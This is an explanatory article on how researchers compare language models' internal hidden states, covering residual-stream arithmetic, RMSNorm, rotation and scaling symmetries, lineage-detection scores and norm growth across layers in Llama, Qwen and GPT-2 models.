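# Comparing the Internal Representations of Language Models Layer by Layer

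## Hidden states and the choices made before any comparison

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector many times before making a prediction. Comparing internal representations means comparing these vectors, whether between early and late stages of one model, between models from different developers, or between generations of a family such as Meta's Llama. Such comparisons are useful because two models can score the same on a test and still reach their answers differently, and test scores alone cannot show how. Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, concluded from such measurements that Llama 3 reaches its answers by a different internal pathway from Llama 1 and 2. How far such a conclusion holds depends first on which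 vectors were compared, and the term "hidden states" can refer to more than one set of them.

### How a model builds a hidden state

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 decoder layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens and is the only place where one token's vector can affect another's. The feed-forward part, a small neural network that many papers call the MLP, works on each token separately.

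Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Write hₗ for a token's vector after layer l, aₗ for the attention output and mₗ for the feed-forward output:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here h₀ is the embedding, hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and aₗ + mₗ is the layer's update. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, unroll the equation to show that a hidden state is the embedding plus the updates from every layer so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In Llama, the feed-forward part works on the stream after attention has added to it. Some other models run the two parts in parallel on the same input, and the sum holds for them too.

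One more step sits in front of each part. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a cheaper form of layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then rescales them. They dropped the subtraction and kept the rescaling. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The formula is:

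RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, g is a learned list of gains, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Doubling x doubles RMS(x), so the result stays the same. Before the gains are applied, every normalised vector has length √d, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. The attention or feed-forward part takes this normalised copy as input, and its output is added to the stream itself, which keeps its raw size.

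### Length, direction and the representation matrix

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

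A toy model with two coordinates shows how a layer adds to a hidden state and how normalization rescales the result. Let a token's vector be (3, 4), which has length 5. The attention part adds (1, −1), which gives (4, 3), and the feed-forward part adds (4, 3), which gives (8, 6). The length has doubled to 10. The cosine between (3, 4) and (8, 6) is 48 / 50, or 0.96, so the direction has hardly changed. The doubling from the feed-forward part does not change the normalized input to the next layer, because RMSNorm (with gains of 1) turns both (4, 3) and (8, 6) into about (1.13, 0.85).

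To compare models, researchers run n texts through each one, keep one vector per text at a chosen layer, and stack the vectors as the rows of an n × d table called the representation matrix. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, built such matrices by running two-digit arithmetic problems through GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. Each row is one problem, such as 23 × 17 =, and there are 4,096 columns. A second model given the same problems yields a matrix whose rows match those of the first line by line, even if its columns mean something different.

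### Where to read the vector

Kumar and colleagues read the residual stream after a layer because that vector is the full state the next layer receives, not just one layer's contribution to it. This is the usual choice, but software can record several other vectors just as easily.

A study can record a layer's feed-forward output or its attention output, and the attention output comes in two versions. Attention has several heads, each of which computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens so far. The layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, and only the product enters the residual stream. In the Llama code of vLLM, a program for running language models, the variable attn_output holds the vector before the projection and output, one line later, holds the vector after it. PyTorch code in Google's Android repository calls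 the vector before the projection context_layer. In the Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both versions have 4,096 coordinates, so readers can't tell from the shape of the data which one a study recorded. The difference matters a good deal when comparing layers. Before the projection, the coordinates belong to the heads of that one layer, so coordinate 700 in layer 5 has no particular relation to coordinate 700 in layer 6. The projection converts the vector to the coordinates of the residual stream, which all layers share.

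Researchers can also use the stream raw or normalised. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares the two using probes (simple trained readouts) that recover the grammatical links in a sentence from hidden states. At their best layers, the probes found 77.55% of the links from raw vectors and 77.41% from normalised ones. The gap passed 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest layers, where raw lengths grow sharply. The choice therefore barely matters for this kind of probe, but it determines the result of a study of vector lengths, because normalisation removes nearly all the variation in them. In Llama-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues measured a standard deviation in length of 19.55 before a layer's first normalisation step and 0.56 after it.

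Most researchers extract hidden states with the Hugging Face library, which returns them as a list. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, from a check of the library's code for Llama and Qwen2, that every entry after the embedding is the raw residual stream except the last, which is taken after the model's final RMSNorm. The library's documentation page *Model outputs* also warns that some models process the last hidden state before returning it. A plot of hidden-state lengths taken straight from the list may therefore show a jump or drop at the final layer that no layer's update produced.

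### Which tokens to keep

A text of twelve tokens has twelve hidden states at every layer, but the representation matrix has only one row for each text. Kumar and colleagues use the state at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. *Linear Probes Transfer* uses the mean of the last eight prompt tokens. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the mean or the maximum over all tokens. The mean and the maximum behaved alike across model families, whereas the last token alone "can be unstable and model-dependent". *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) pools only over the tokens that the model generates, leaving out the prompt.

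"The answer token" is also ambiguous. A model predicts its answer from the hidden state one position before the answer. The answer token gets its own hidden state one step later, when the model takes it as input to predict the next token. A reply in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* describes a small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, in which the two hidden states had only moderate cosine similarity.

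The order of averaging and computing the cosine also affects the result. *ShortGPT* (2024) computes a cosine for each token and averages the cosines. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors first and computes one cosine from the means. Suppose a text of two tokens has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one set of hidden states and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in another. The cosine for each token is 0, so the average is 0. Both mean vectors are (0.5, 0.5), so their cosine is 1.

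Researchers need to decide separately whether to include the first token. It often serves as a "sink", a token to which the model pays heavy attention regardless of its content. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that once the sink has formed, its normalised hidden state stays almost fixed through the remaining layers, while the states of all other tokens drift. Including it therefore raises the average cosine between distant layers. It can affect average length far more. Gupta and colleagues found an average vector length of 44 in Llama-2-7B and a maximum of 3,288. Vectors that long are produced by massive activations and usually belong to the first token. If a prompt has one vector of length 3,288 and the rest are 44, the average length is 368 for ten tokens and 47 for a thousand, so two studies of the same model and layer could report either figure depending on prompt length.

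### Layer numbers, prompts and tokenisers

A model with 32 layers has 33 states per token if the embedding is counted, and researchers disagree about whether to count it. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-2-7B with 33 layers, while Gupta and colleagues list it with 32. *Linear Probes Transfer* numbers the layers from 0, so its "layer 16" is the state after the seventeenth layer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts write hₗ for the vector that enters layer l, while Gupta and colleagues use it for the vector that leaves layer l. Being off by one is probably harmless in the middle of a deep model, but less so near the end. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers change the residual stream more, relative to its length, than the layers just before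 them.

The prompt determines what the last token is. Kumar and colleagues open every problem with "Output ONLY a number", because GPT-J and Pythia otherwise often continued into other text. They add no line break at the end, so the equals sign remains the final token. They also exclude models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, on the grounds that it changes how a model follows a prompt. Assistants also use a chat template, a set of markers around each message that show who is speaking. With the template on, the last prompt token is typically a marker and not a word of the question, so comparing a base model with its chat version "at the last token" may mean comparing two different symbols. The surrounding text matters for single words too, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) treats the context in which a word appears as a separate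 design decision.

Differences between tokenisers are the hardest problem, because a token in one model can have no counterpart in another. Kumar and colleagues report that every whole number up to 520 is a single token for GPT-J, up to 530 for Pythia and up to 999 for Llama 3.1. A number such as 777 can thus be one token with one hidden state in Llama and several tokens elsewhere. They therefore kept only the 3,023 of 10,000 multiplication problems whose answer is a single token in all three models. Others keep the split words and choose a rule for representing each one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) takes the hidden state of a word's last token, and *From Associations to Activations* averages over all the word's tokens. Tamo and colleagues, who compare prompts in different languages, average over the entire prompt, because matching individual tokens across sequences of different lengths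 adds noise. Csordás and colleagues used only a pair of models with the same tokeniser when they trained maps from one model's hidden states to another's. Even models in the same family can have different tokenisers; Llama 3, for example, has a larger vocabulary than its predecessors, about 128,000 tokens.

### One label, several measurements

Two studies can both report "cosine similarity across layers" and measure different things. *ShortGPT* compares the same token's hidden states before and after a layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also compares hidden states in adjacent layers, finds values above 0.95 in a run of late layers and labels those layers idle. Csordás and colleagues got values "often close to 1" for neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, but considered it more informative to compare a layer's update with the residual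 stream it is added to. That cosine is near zero at the first layer, mostly negative through much of the first half, and turns positive around the middle. Tamo and colleagues compare an English prompt with its translation at the same layer, so their figure doesn't measure change from layer to layer. Horawalavithana and colleagues compare consecutive layers using what they call context vectors, which are taken after self-attention. Their values for the three Llama generations stay below 0.4 and sometimes fall below zero.

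The toy model from earlier shows how much the cosine depends on which vectors are compared. Its first layer moved the token from (3, 4) to (8, 6), an update of (5, 2). The cosine between the two hidden states is 0.96, while the cosine between the update and the old hidden state is 0.85. If the second layer's attention part then adds (1, 1) and its feed-forward part adds nothing, the hidden state goes from (8, 6) to (9, 7), with a cosine of 0.9998. But the attention outputs of the two layers, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The low values reported by Horawalavithana and colleagues and the 0.95 from *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* most likely also describe different kinds of vector, so the gap between them is little evidence that the Llama models change their hidden states far more drastically.

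### Who can take these measurements

All of this requires access to activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. Companies that sell a closed model through an online interface return text and sometimes token probabilities, but no hidden states. They can study their own models internally. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. Outsiders cannot do such a study or compare Claude's hidden states with GPT's, so published comparisons across companies use models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

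Hardware and storage limit which hidden states researchers can collect. Csordás and colleagues read most of their Llama activations through NDIF, a service that runs open models for researchers, and used their own graphics processors for models it did not offer. Gupta and colleagues stored the vectors of one million tokens before and after every normalisation step. This took about 4 terabytes for Llama-3-8B, which they give as their reason for not studying models with more than 8 billion parameters.

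## When the vectors of two models can be compared directly

The simplest way to compare the hidden states of two models is to take the cosine between their vectors for the same token. If both models use 4,096 coordinates, the cosine can always be computed, but it is informative only if each coordinate, such as coordinate 700, has the same role in both models. One way to test that assumption is to build an equivalent copy of a model, which gives exactly the same outputs but has different internal vectors. If a measure reports a large difference between a model and its equivalent copy, that difference has no effect on what the model writes.

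### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation turns all vectors together about the origin, so it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In matrix form it is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which mathematicians call orthogonal. (Mirror reflections also meet this condition, and everything below holds for them too.) A vector's root-mean-square size depends only on its length and its number of coordinates, so a rotation leaves that size alone. With all gains set to 1, it follows that:

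RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x)

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used this property to compress Llama models to 4-bit numbers. Their method includes a recipe for a rotated copy:

1. Absorb the gains. A matrix W that receives a normalised vector multiplied by the gains g can do the multiplication itself. Replace W with W diag(g), where diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and set the gains to 1.
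2. Replace every embedding e with Qe.
3. Replace every matrix W that reads the stream with WQᵀ, which undoes the rotation first. These are the query, key and value matrices, the input matrices of the feed-forward part, and the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into predictions.
4. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with QW. These are the attention part's output projection and the last matrix of the feed-forward part.

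A model that reuses its embedding table as the final output matrix needs two separate tables before this works.

The rotation cancels at every layer. The stream starts as Qh₀ instead of h₀. The first attention part undoes the rotation as it reads, computes the same queries, keys and values as before, and adds Qa₁ where the original adds a₁. The stream is now Q(h₀ + a₁), and the feed-forward part works the same way. After the last layer, the output matrix undoes the rotation, so the predictions match the original model's.

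In the toy model from the previous section, a token's vector went from (3, 4) to (8, 6) in one layer. A quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so the copy's vector goes from (−4, 3) to (−6, 8). The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths, 5 and 10, and the cosine between the two states, 0.96. But the cosine between the original's (3, 4) and the copy's (−4, 3) is 0, and a half turn would have made it −1. With 4,096 coordinates and a random rotation, the cosine between a hidden state and its rotated version averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so by this measure a model would look unrelated to a rotated copy of itself.

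Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotation to make a model's vectors easier to store in 4 bits. The vectors entering the feed-forward part of the tenth layer in Llama-2-7B are hard to store this way because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. The rotation spreads each coordinate over all the others, which removes these outliers without changing the model's outputs, apart from rounding. It preserves the length of a hidden state but not the size of individual coordinates.

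Older models such as GPT-2 use full layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this subtraction is a matrix multiplication, which neighbouring weights can absorb. That leaves RMSNorm, so rotated copies of these models exist too.

### Changing the scale

Multiplying the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by a constant c also multiplies the stream by c at every layer. RMSNorm cancels this factor, just as it cancelled the doubling in the toy model, so each attention and feed-forward part receives the same input as before.

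Real implementations add a tiny constant ε, typically 0.00001 or less, to the mean of the squares before taking the root, to prevent division by zero. So the copy is exact only if its builder also multiplies ε by c². Otherwise, the discrepancy is negligible for most values of c, but it grows if c shrinks the stream until its mean square is close to ε.

The factor c must be the same at every layer, because the model adds every update to a sum already multiplied by c. If c is 10, the average vector length of 44 that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B becomes 440, but the ratio between the lengths at any two layers doesn't change. Raw lengths from two models may therefore be in different units, which makes them hard to compare directly. Multiplying by c doesn't affect cosines.

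### Transforming the values inside an attention head

The third symmetry sits inside the attention part and never touches the residual stream. Each head has a value matrix V, which turns each normalised vector x into a shorter value vector, and its own slice O of the output projection, which carries the result back to the stream. Between the two, the head takes a weighted average over tokens with weights p₁, p₂ and so on. Take any invertible matrix C, replace V with CV and replace O with OC⁻¹:

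Σₜ pₜ (OC⁻¹)(CVxₜ) = Σₜ pₜ OVxₜ

The weights pₜ are plain numbers, so C can be factored out of the average, and its inverse then cancels it. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, discuss this as a way to disguise a stolen model. C can stretch and skew as well as rotate, and it can be different for every head in every layer. (In Llama 3 8B, each group of four heads shares one value matrix, so it must also share one C.) Queries and keys offer less freedom in Llama because position information is added to them after projection, which, as Ashkboos and colleagues point out, prevents a general rotation from being merged into the weights.

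This symmetry applies to the attention output before the projection. Suppose one head gives (1, 0) in both layer 5 and layer 6, so the cosine between the layers is 1. If we rotate only layer 6's values by a quarter turn and adjust its output projection to compensate, layer 6 gives (0, 1) and the cosine becomes 0, but the model still produces exactly the same text. Using C = 10I instead would make the vector ten times longer. For this kind of vector, even a comparison between two layers of one model therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, which matters later for the Llama study.

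| Change to the model | Length of hidden states | Cosine between hidden states in two of its layers | Cosine with another model's hidden states | Attention output before projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the stream by Q | same | same | changes | same |
| Scale the stream by c | c times as long | same | same | same |
| Transform one head's values by C | same | same | same | changes |

### Why a raw cosine between separate training runs has no fixed meaning

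Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which for each text depends only on the model's outputs. A model and its rotated copy have the same outputs, so the loss doesn't favor either one. The starting weights usually don't either, because developers draw them at random from a distribution with no special direction. Two separate runs therefore have no reason to end up with the same coordinate system. The cosine pairs coordinate 1 with coordinate 1, coordinate 2 with coordinate 2 and so on, so its value depends on how the two systems happen to line up. For any single token, it could take any value between −1 and 1, depending on which rotated copy of the second model is used.

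Equal width makes the sum computable, but it does not make coordinate 700 the same thing in both models. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, also start from the premise that the hidden spaces of different models have no coordinate correspondence.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that no rule can recover the correspondence between two models' coordinates from their behaviour alone. Suppose a rule uses only inputs and outputs to produce a map from one model's coordinates to the other's. If the second model is replaced by a copy with relabelled coordinates, its behaviour stays the same, so the rule has to return the same map. But the correct map is now different, because the coordinates have moved. Any workable method therefore has to use the activations or the weights.

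Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from the same developer and both use 1,536 coordinates, but they were pretrained separately. Sweeney tried to predict one model's hidden states from the other's and scored the predictions on held-out text with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Assuming that coordinate i in one model matches coordinate i in the other gave an R² of −0.971. The best rotation gave 0.146, and an unrestricted linear map (with a penalty on large weights) gave 0.467. Aligning the coordinates helps a lot, but the differences left after the best rotation show that these two models are not just rotated copies of each other.

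Theus and colleagues found the same mismatch in the weights. Averaging the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models normally produces a much worse model than either. They found paths between such models along which the loss rose little or not at all, but only after aligning the heads, the feed-forward units and the residual stream. They aligned the residual stream with a single rotation for the whole network. The other way to handle the mismatch is to use measures that ignore rotation, which a later section defines.

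### The case for preferred coordinates

One objection to the argument so far is that it absorbs the gains into other weights, whereas trained models keep them separate. Llama is released with one gain per coordinate at each normalisation step. Suppose a two-coordinate model has gains of 2 and 1. A 90-degree rotation is harmless if the two gains are also swapped. After a 45-degree rotation, the same operation needs the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and a list with one gain per coordinate can't represent the two 0.5 entries.

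Sweeney proves that if the gains stay explicit and no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation step, the only orthogonal changes that preserve the model's form are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Sweeney checked five public checkpoints, including Llama-3.2-1B, and found no two coordinates with identical gains throughout. Applying random signed permutations to five models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3.1-8B, changed the raw output scores by at most 0.00013. GPT-2 subtracts the mean, so flipping individual signs does not preserve its form, and doing so changed the scores by about 106.

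The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, gives a second reason to think that some coordinates are special. AdamW, the usual choice, sets each weight's step size using a running average of that weight's squared gradient, so AdamW's path through training depends on the axes even though the loss does not. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence by rotating the gradient to better axes before each step and rotating the resulting update back, which would gain nothing if the axes made no difference to the optimiser. On models with up to 8 billion active parameters, this method needed roughly three quarters of the training that AdamW needed for the same result.

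The objection is right about a single run. A trained model's coordinates are not an arbitrary rotation of some underlying structure, and it can make sense to ask what one coordinate does. But the same coordinate may not do the same thing in two runs. AdamW applies the same rule to every coordinate, so exchanging coordinates 17 and 203 in the starting weights would exchange them in the finished model. The random starting weights therefore determine which coordinate gets which role, and with which sign. With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,096! × 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible signed permutations. The cosine between vectors from two runs can therefore be low even when the models differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates.

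For the two Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters, even the best signed permutation of the coordinates left the held-out R² at about −0.7. Sweeney then kept only the coordinates that had the same partner and sign on four different sets of prompts, which left 15 of 1,536, or about 1%. These few seem to correspond. Six of the pairs had opposite signs, and pushing the matched coordinates in opposite directions shifted the two models' outputs in a similar way, with an average correlation of 0.189, compared with −0.021 without the sign flip.

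### Models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually keeps its coordinates in the same positions. Sweeney tested this by matching the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B to those of its mathematics version without assuming that the order was the same. The procedure matched 96.2% of the coordinates to the same position in the other model, and 100% for the instruction-tuned version. Within such a family, the cosine between two models' hidden states therefore compares corresponding coordinates.

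The exception is a descendant whose coordinates someone has deliberately relabelled. Sweeney averaged two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the resulting model classified news articles with 91% accuracy. Applying a signed permutation to one of the two before averaging reduced accuracy to 27%, and realigning the coordinates restored it to 91%. An ordinary downloaded model is unlikely to have been permuted this way, but one with no documented history might have been.

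#### Qwen2.5-32B and its variants

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, directly compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B with those of three models descended from it. They wrote 100 questions about medical procedure codes and 100 matching statements. For example, one question asks for the description of code 87.15, and the matching statement says that it is "contrast radiogram of sinus". At each layer, they computed the cosine between the final token's hidden state in each descendant and in the base model for the same text. The instruction-tuned variant averaged 0.966 on questions and 0.976 on statements. The reasoning variant also stayed close to the base. The distilled variant, which was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.808 and 0.892. In all three variants,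 questions diverged more than statements.

The researchers conclude that post-training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact. The cosines are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. A statement already contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to recall it, and similar vectors at the end of a statement can't show that recall works as before. The final token of a question comes just before the reply, which post-training changes, so we would expect a larger shift there even if the model understood the question in the same way. The researchers note that public variants can differ in several training stages, which makes the comparison observational.

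A variant's distance from the base model also doesn't track its performance. When prompted for direct answers to the wider set of medical-code questions, the base model scored 22%, the distilled variant 37.5%, the instruction-tuned variant 38% and the reasoning variant 48%. The reasoning variant stayed near the base model but was more than twice as accurate. The distilled variant moved furthest from the base model but scored about the same as the instruction-tuned variant, and it scored lower than that variant when the prompt asked for an explanation.

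If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.966, the difference between them is still √(2 − 2 × 0.966) ≈ 0.26 times that length. A difference of that size can change a prediction if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

#### Unlearning

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) offer the best illustration in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, because they also measured behaviour and intervened on the hidden states. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of them. In the English version of the Qwen experiment, the score on those questions fell from 93 to about 3, but the cosines between the model's vectors before and after unlearning stayed high through the early and middle layers and dropped only near the end.

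The cosines alone could not show whether the facts survived. Xiang and colleagues found that even unrelated questions had high cosines in the base model, so a high value for the same question proves little. Hidden states often share a large common component. If every state consists of a shared vector of length 10 plus an individual part of length 2 at right angles to everything else, any two states have a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96, regardless of the texts. They also warn in a footnote that a high cosine does not guarantee that a model is using the same facts. Projecting the same data onto the two directions of greatest variation separated the two models by layer 10 for Chinese questions, well before the late drop in cosine.

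In an intervention, Xiang and colleagues made a model unlearn a different group of authors, measured the average shift in hidden states, and subtracted that shift from the hidden states of the original unlearned model as it ran. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Much of the information was evidently still there, and the late change in the vectors had mostly suppressed it. The cosines point to the same conclusion, but the recovered answers are better evidence for it.

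#### Learning a second language

Checkpoints from one training run share coordinates for the same reason that descendants of a common model do, but this does not guarantee high cosines at every depth. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English, continued with German or Finnish, and compared the later checkpoints with the English-only one. For English sentences, the cosines were between 0.76 and 0.87 in the two layers, but in the embeddings, before the first layer, they were −0.134 after German and −0.109 after Finnish.

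The results for the new languages are stranger. As the model trained on Finnish, its second-layer states for Finnish sentences became more similar to those of the model that had never seen Finnish, with the cosine rising from 0.704 to 0.810. German sentences showed a similar rise. It is hard to see why learning a language should make a model represent it more like a model that doesn't know it. Benymon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that all hidden states may have drifted towards a few shared directions, and they say the cosine cannot distinguish this from real reorganisation. With one run per condition and 20 sentences per language, the figures are best taken as a reason for caution about the measure.

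#### A changed training objective

Inheritance can also show up in patterns within each model. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, studied Dream-7B, which its developers made by retraining Qwen2.5 as a diffusion model. A diffusion model fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The team plotted the adjacent-layer cosine against depth for each model. Dream's curve closely followed Qwen2.5's. The curve for LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, differed, with values above 0.95 across roughly its first 13 layers.

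Each cosine here is computed within one model, so rotating either model's vectors would not change the result, and LLaDA can be included even though it shares no ancestor with the other models. The comparison is less informative, though, because two models can have the same curve while their vectors point in completely different directions at every layer. The study supports the claim that the starting model's depth pattern persisted after the training objective changed. The contrast with LLaDA is weaker evidence about diffusion training itself, because the team could find no other model of its size trained that way from scratch.

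### Tracing a model's lineage

If derived models stay close to their originals, similar hidden states might reveal undocumented ancestry. This could help in licence disputes, because some developers have presented fine-tuned versions of other companies' models as their own. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that runs 200 items from the TruthfulQA question set through both models and compares their hidden states with CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.9973 against it, while unrelated models scored 0.2223. Llemma, which was trained from Llama 2 for another 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.9962, although the cosine similarity between the two models' raw weights was only 0.01.

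Tang and colleagues later found a much narrower gap when they applied the same procedure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the level below which *REEF* treats models as unrelated. The scores are inflated partly because the procedure used only 200 texts for vectors with thousands of coordinates. A corrected score lowered the averages to 0.801 and 0.646, but the two groups still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which Tang and colleagues labeled as unrelated to it, and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. The *SELF* paper also reports that the test often flags independent models as derived.

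The method does better at ranking suspected parent models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models with known parents, and the true parent ranked first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. The paper also describes dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing CKA, which stops a few large coordinates from dominating the score. Differences in this kind of preprocessing and in the choice of models may explain part of the gap between the original results and those of Tang and colleagues.

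Some of the disagreement is about what counts as descent. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and was trained to imitate the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.67 and 0.62 against those two, and *REEF* counts these scores as correctly identifying its origins. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, say a model descends from another only if it inherited weights, so a student trained from fresh weights is not a descendant however well it imitates its teacher. On that definition, treating 0.67 as evidence of descent would be a false alarm. The score is also below the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated pairs.

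Thakur and Khoury use only the weights to test whether one model descends from another. For each feed-forward part, they multiply the output matrix by the input matrix to get a product M, remove the component that all trained models of this kind share, and compare the remainders to get a score. In small controlled experiments, the score separated every descendant from every independent or distilled model. In a case study on Llama 2, it also separated three known descendants from seven independent models with the same architecture. Reordering or rescaling the units inside a feed-forward part doesn't change M, but a rotation Q of the residual stream turns M into QMQᵀ, so the test could miss a rotated copy unless someone aligned the two streams first.

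Tang and colleagues avoid that weakness by recording quantities that rotation does not affect: how strongly each layer updates the hidden state, how the update changes from one layer to the next, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. These quantities describe a path through the layers but not its direction.

These scores are unaffected by rotation, so none of them can show whether raw cosines between two models are safe to use. When *REEF* permuted the coordinates of Llama-2-7B, the CKA with the original stayed at 1.0, while the cosine between the weights fell to 0. Checking whether raw cosines are safe requires comparing the coordinates themselves, as Sweeney's matching does. In that matching, every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was in the same place as in its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The share was 91.5% for a sibling, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 0.2%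 for Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation.

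## Magnitude across layers

Rotating a model's residual stream leaves the lengths of its hidden states unchanged, and rescaling it multiplies them all by one constant factor. Length is therefore easier to compare between models than direction, as long as the comparison allows for that factor. The usual summary is the norm profile, which is the average length of the hidden state plotted against layer number. For n tokens, its value at layer l is:

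Nₗ = (‖hₗ⁽¹⁾‖ + … + ‖hₗ⁽ⁿ⁾‖) / n

Here hₗ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the hidden state of token i after layer l.

### Why lengths tend to grow

Engineers use the term pre-norm for models such as Llama, in which RMSNorm acts only on the copy that each part reads. Nothing resets the length of the stream, so its growth depends on the size of the updates and the angle at which they arrive. For a stream h and an update u:

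‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The middle term is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. If the stream starts at length 1 and each of 48 layers adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the final length is √49, or 7. If every update points in the same direction as the stream, the final length is 49. Growth is common but not guaranteed, because an update that points against the stream can shorten it.

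GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, fits neither pattern. Measurements from 2023 show an ordinary token's hidden state getting about 4.5% longer at each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. That rate would multiply its length by 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 over all 48 layers, and by 4.9 over the 36 layers where it held. Two models with similar total growth can have quite different profiles. The right-angled updates above reach a factor of 7 by the end, close to 8.3, but they reach 5 by the halfway point, when steady growth has reached only 2.9.

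To grow by a constant percentage, the residual stream needs a larger update at each layer, even though normalisation keeps the input to every part at about the same size. In GPT-2 XL, this increase seems to be built into the weights. The matrices that carry each head's values back to the stream get larger with depth at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs. When the feed-forward parts receive random vectors of a fixed size, the size of their outputs also grows exponentially between layers 30 and 43.

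The favoured explanation, still a hypothesis, is that layers can overshadow old content more easily than they can cancel it. Suppose an earlier layer has written (100, 0) to the stream. To erase it, a later layer must add exactly (−100, 0). But the normalised input is the same whether the stream is (100, 0) or (50, 0), so the layer adds the same update in both cases and can erase at most one of them. Making each new update slightly larger avoids the need for exact cancellation. If the stream's length grows by 4.5% per layer, an old contribution falls to half its original share of that length in about 16 layers. Some cancellation does happen, since hidden states get shorter over part of the depth in some EleutherAI models.

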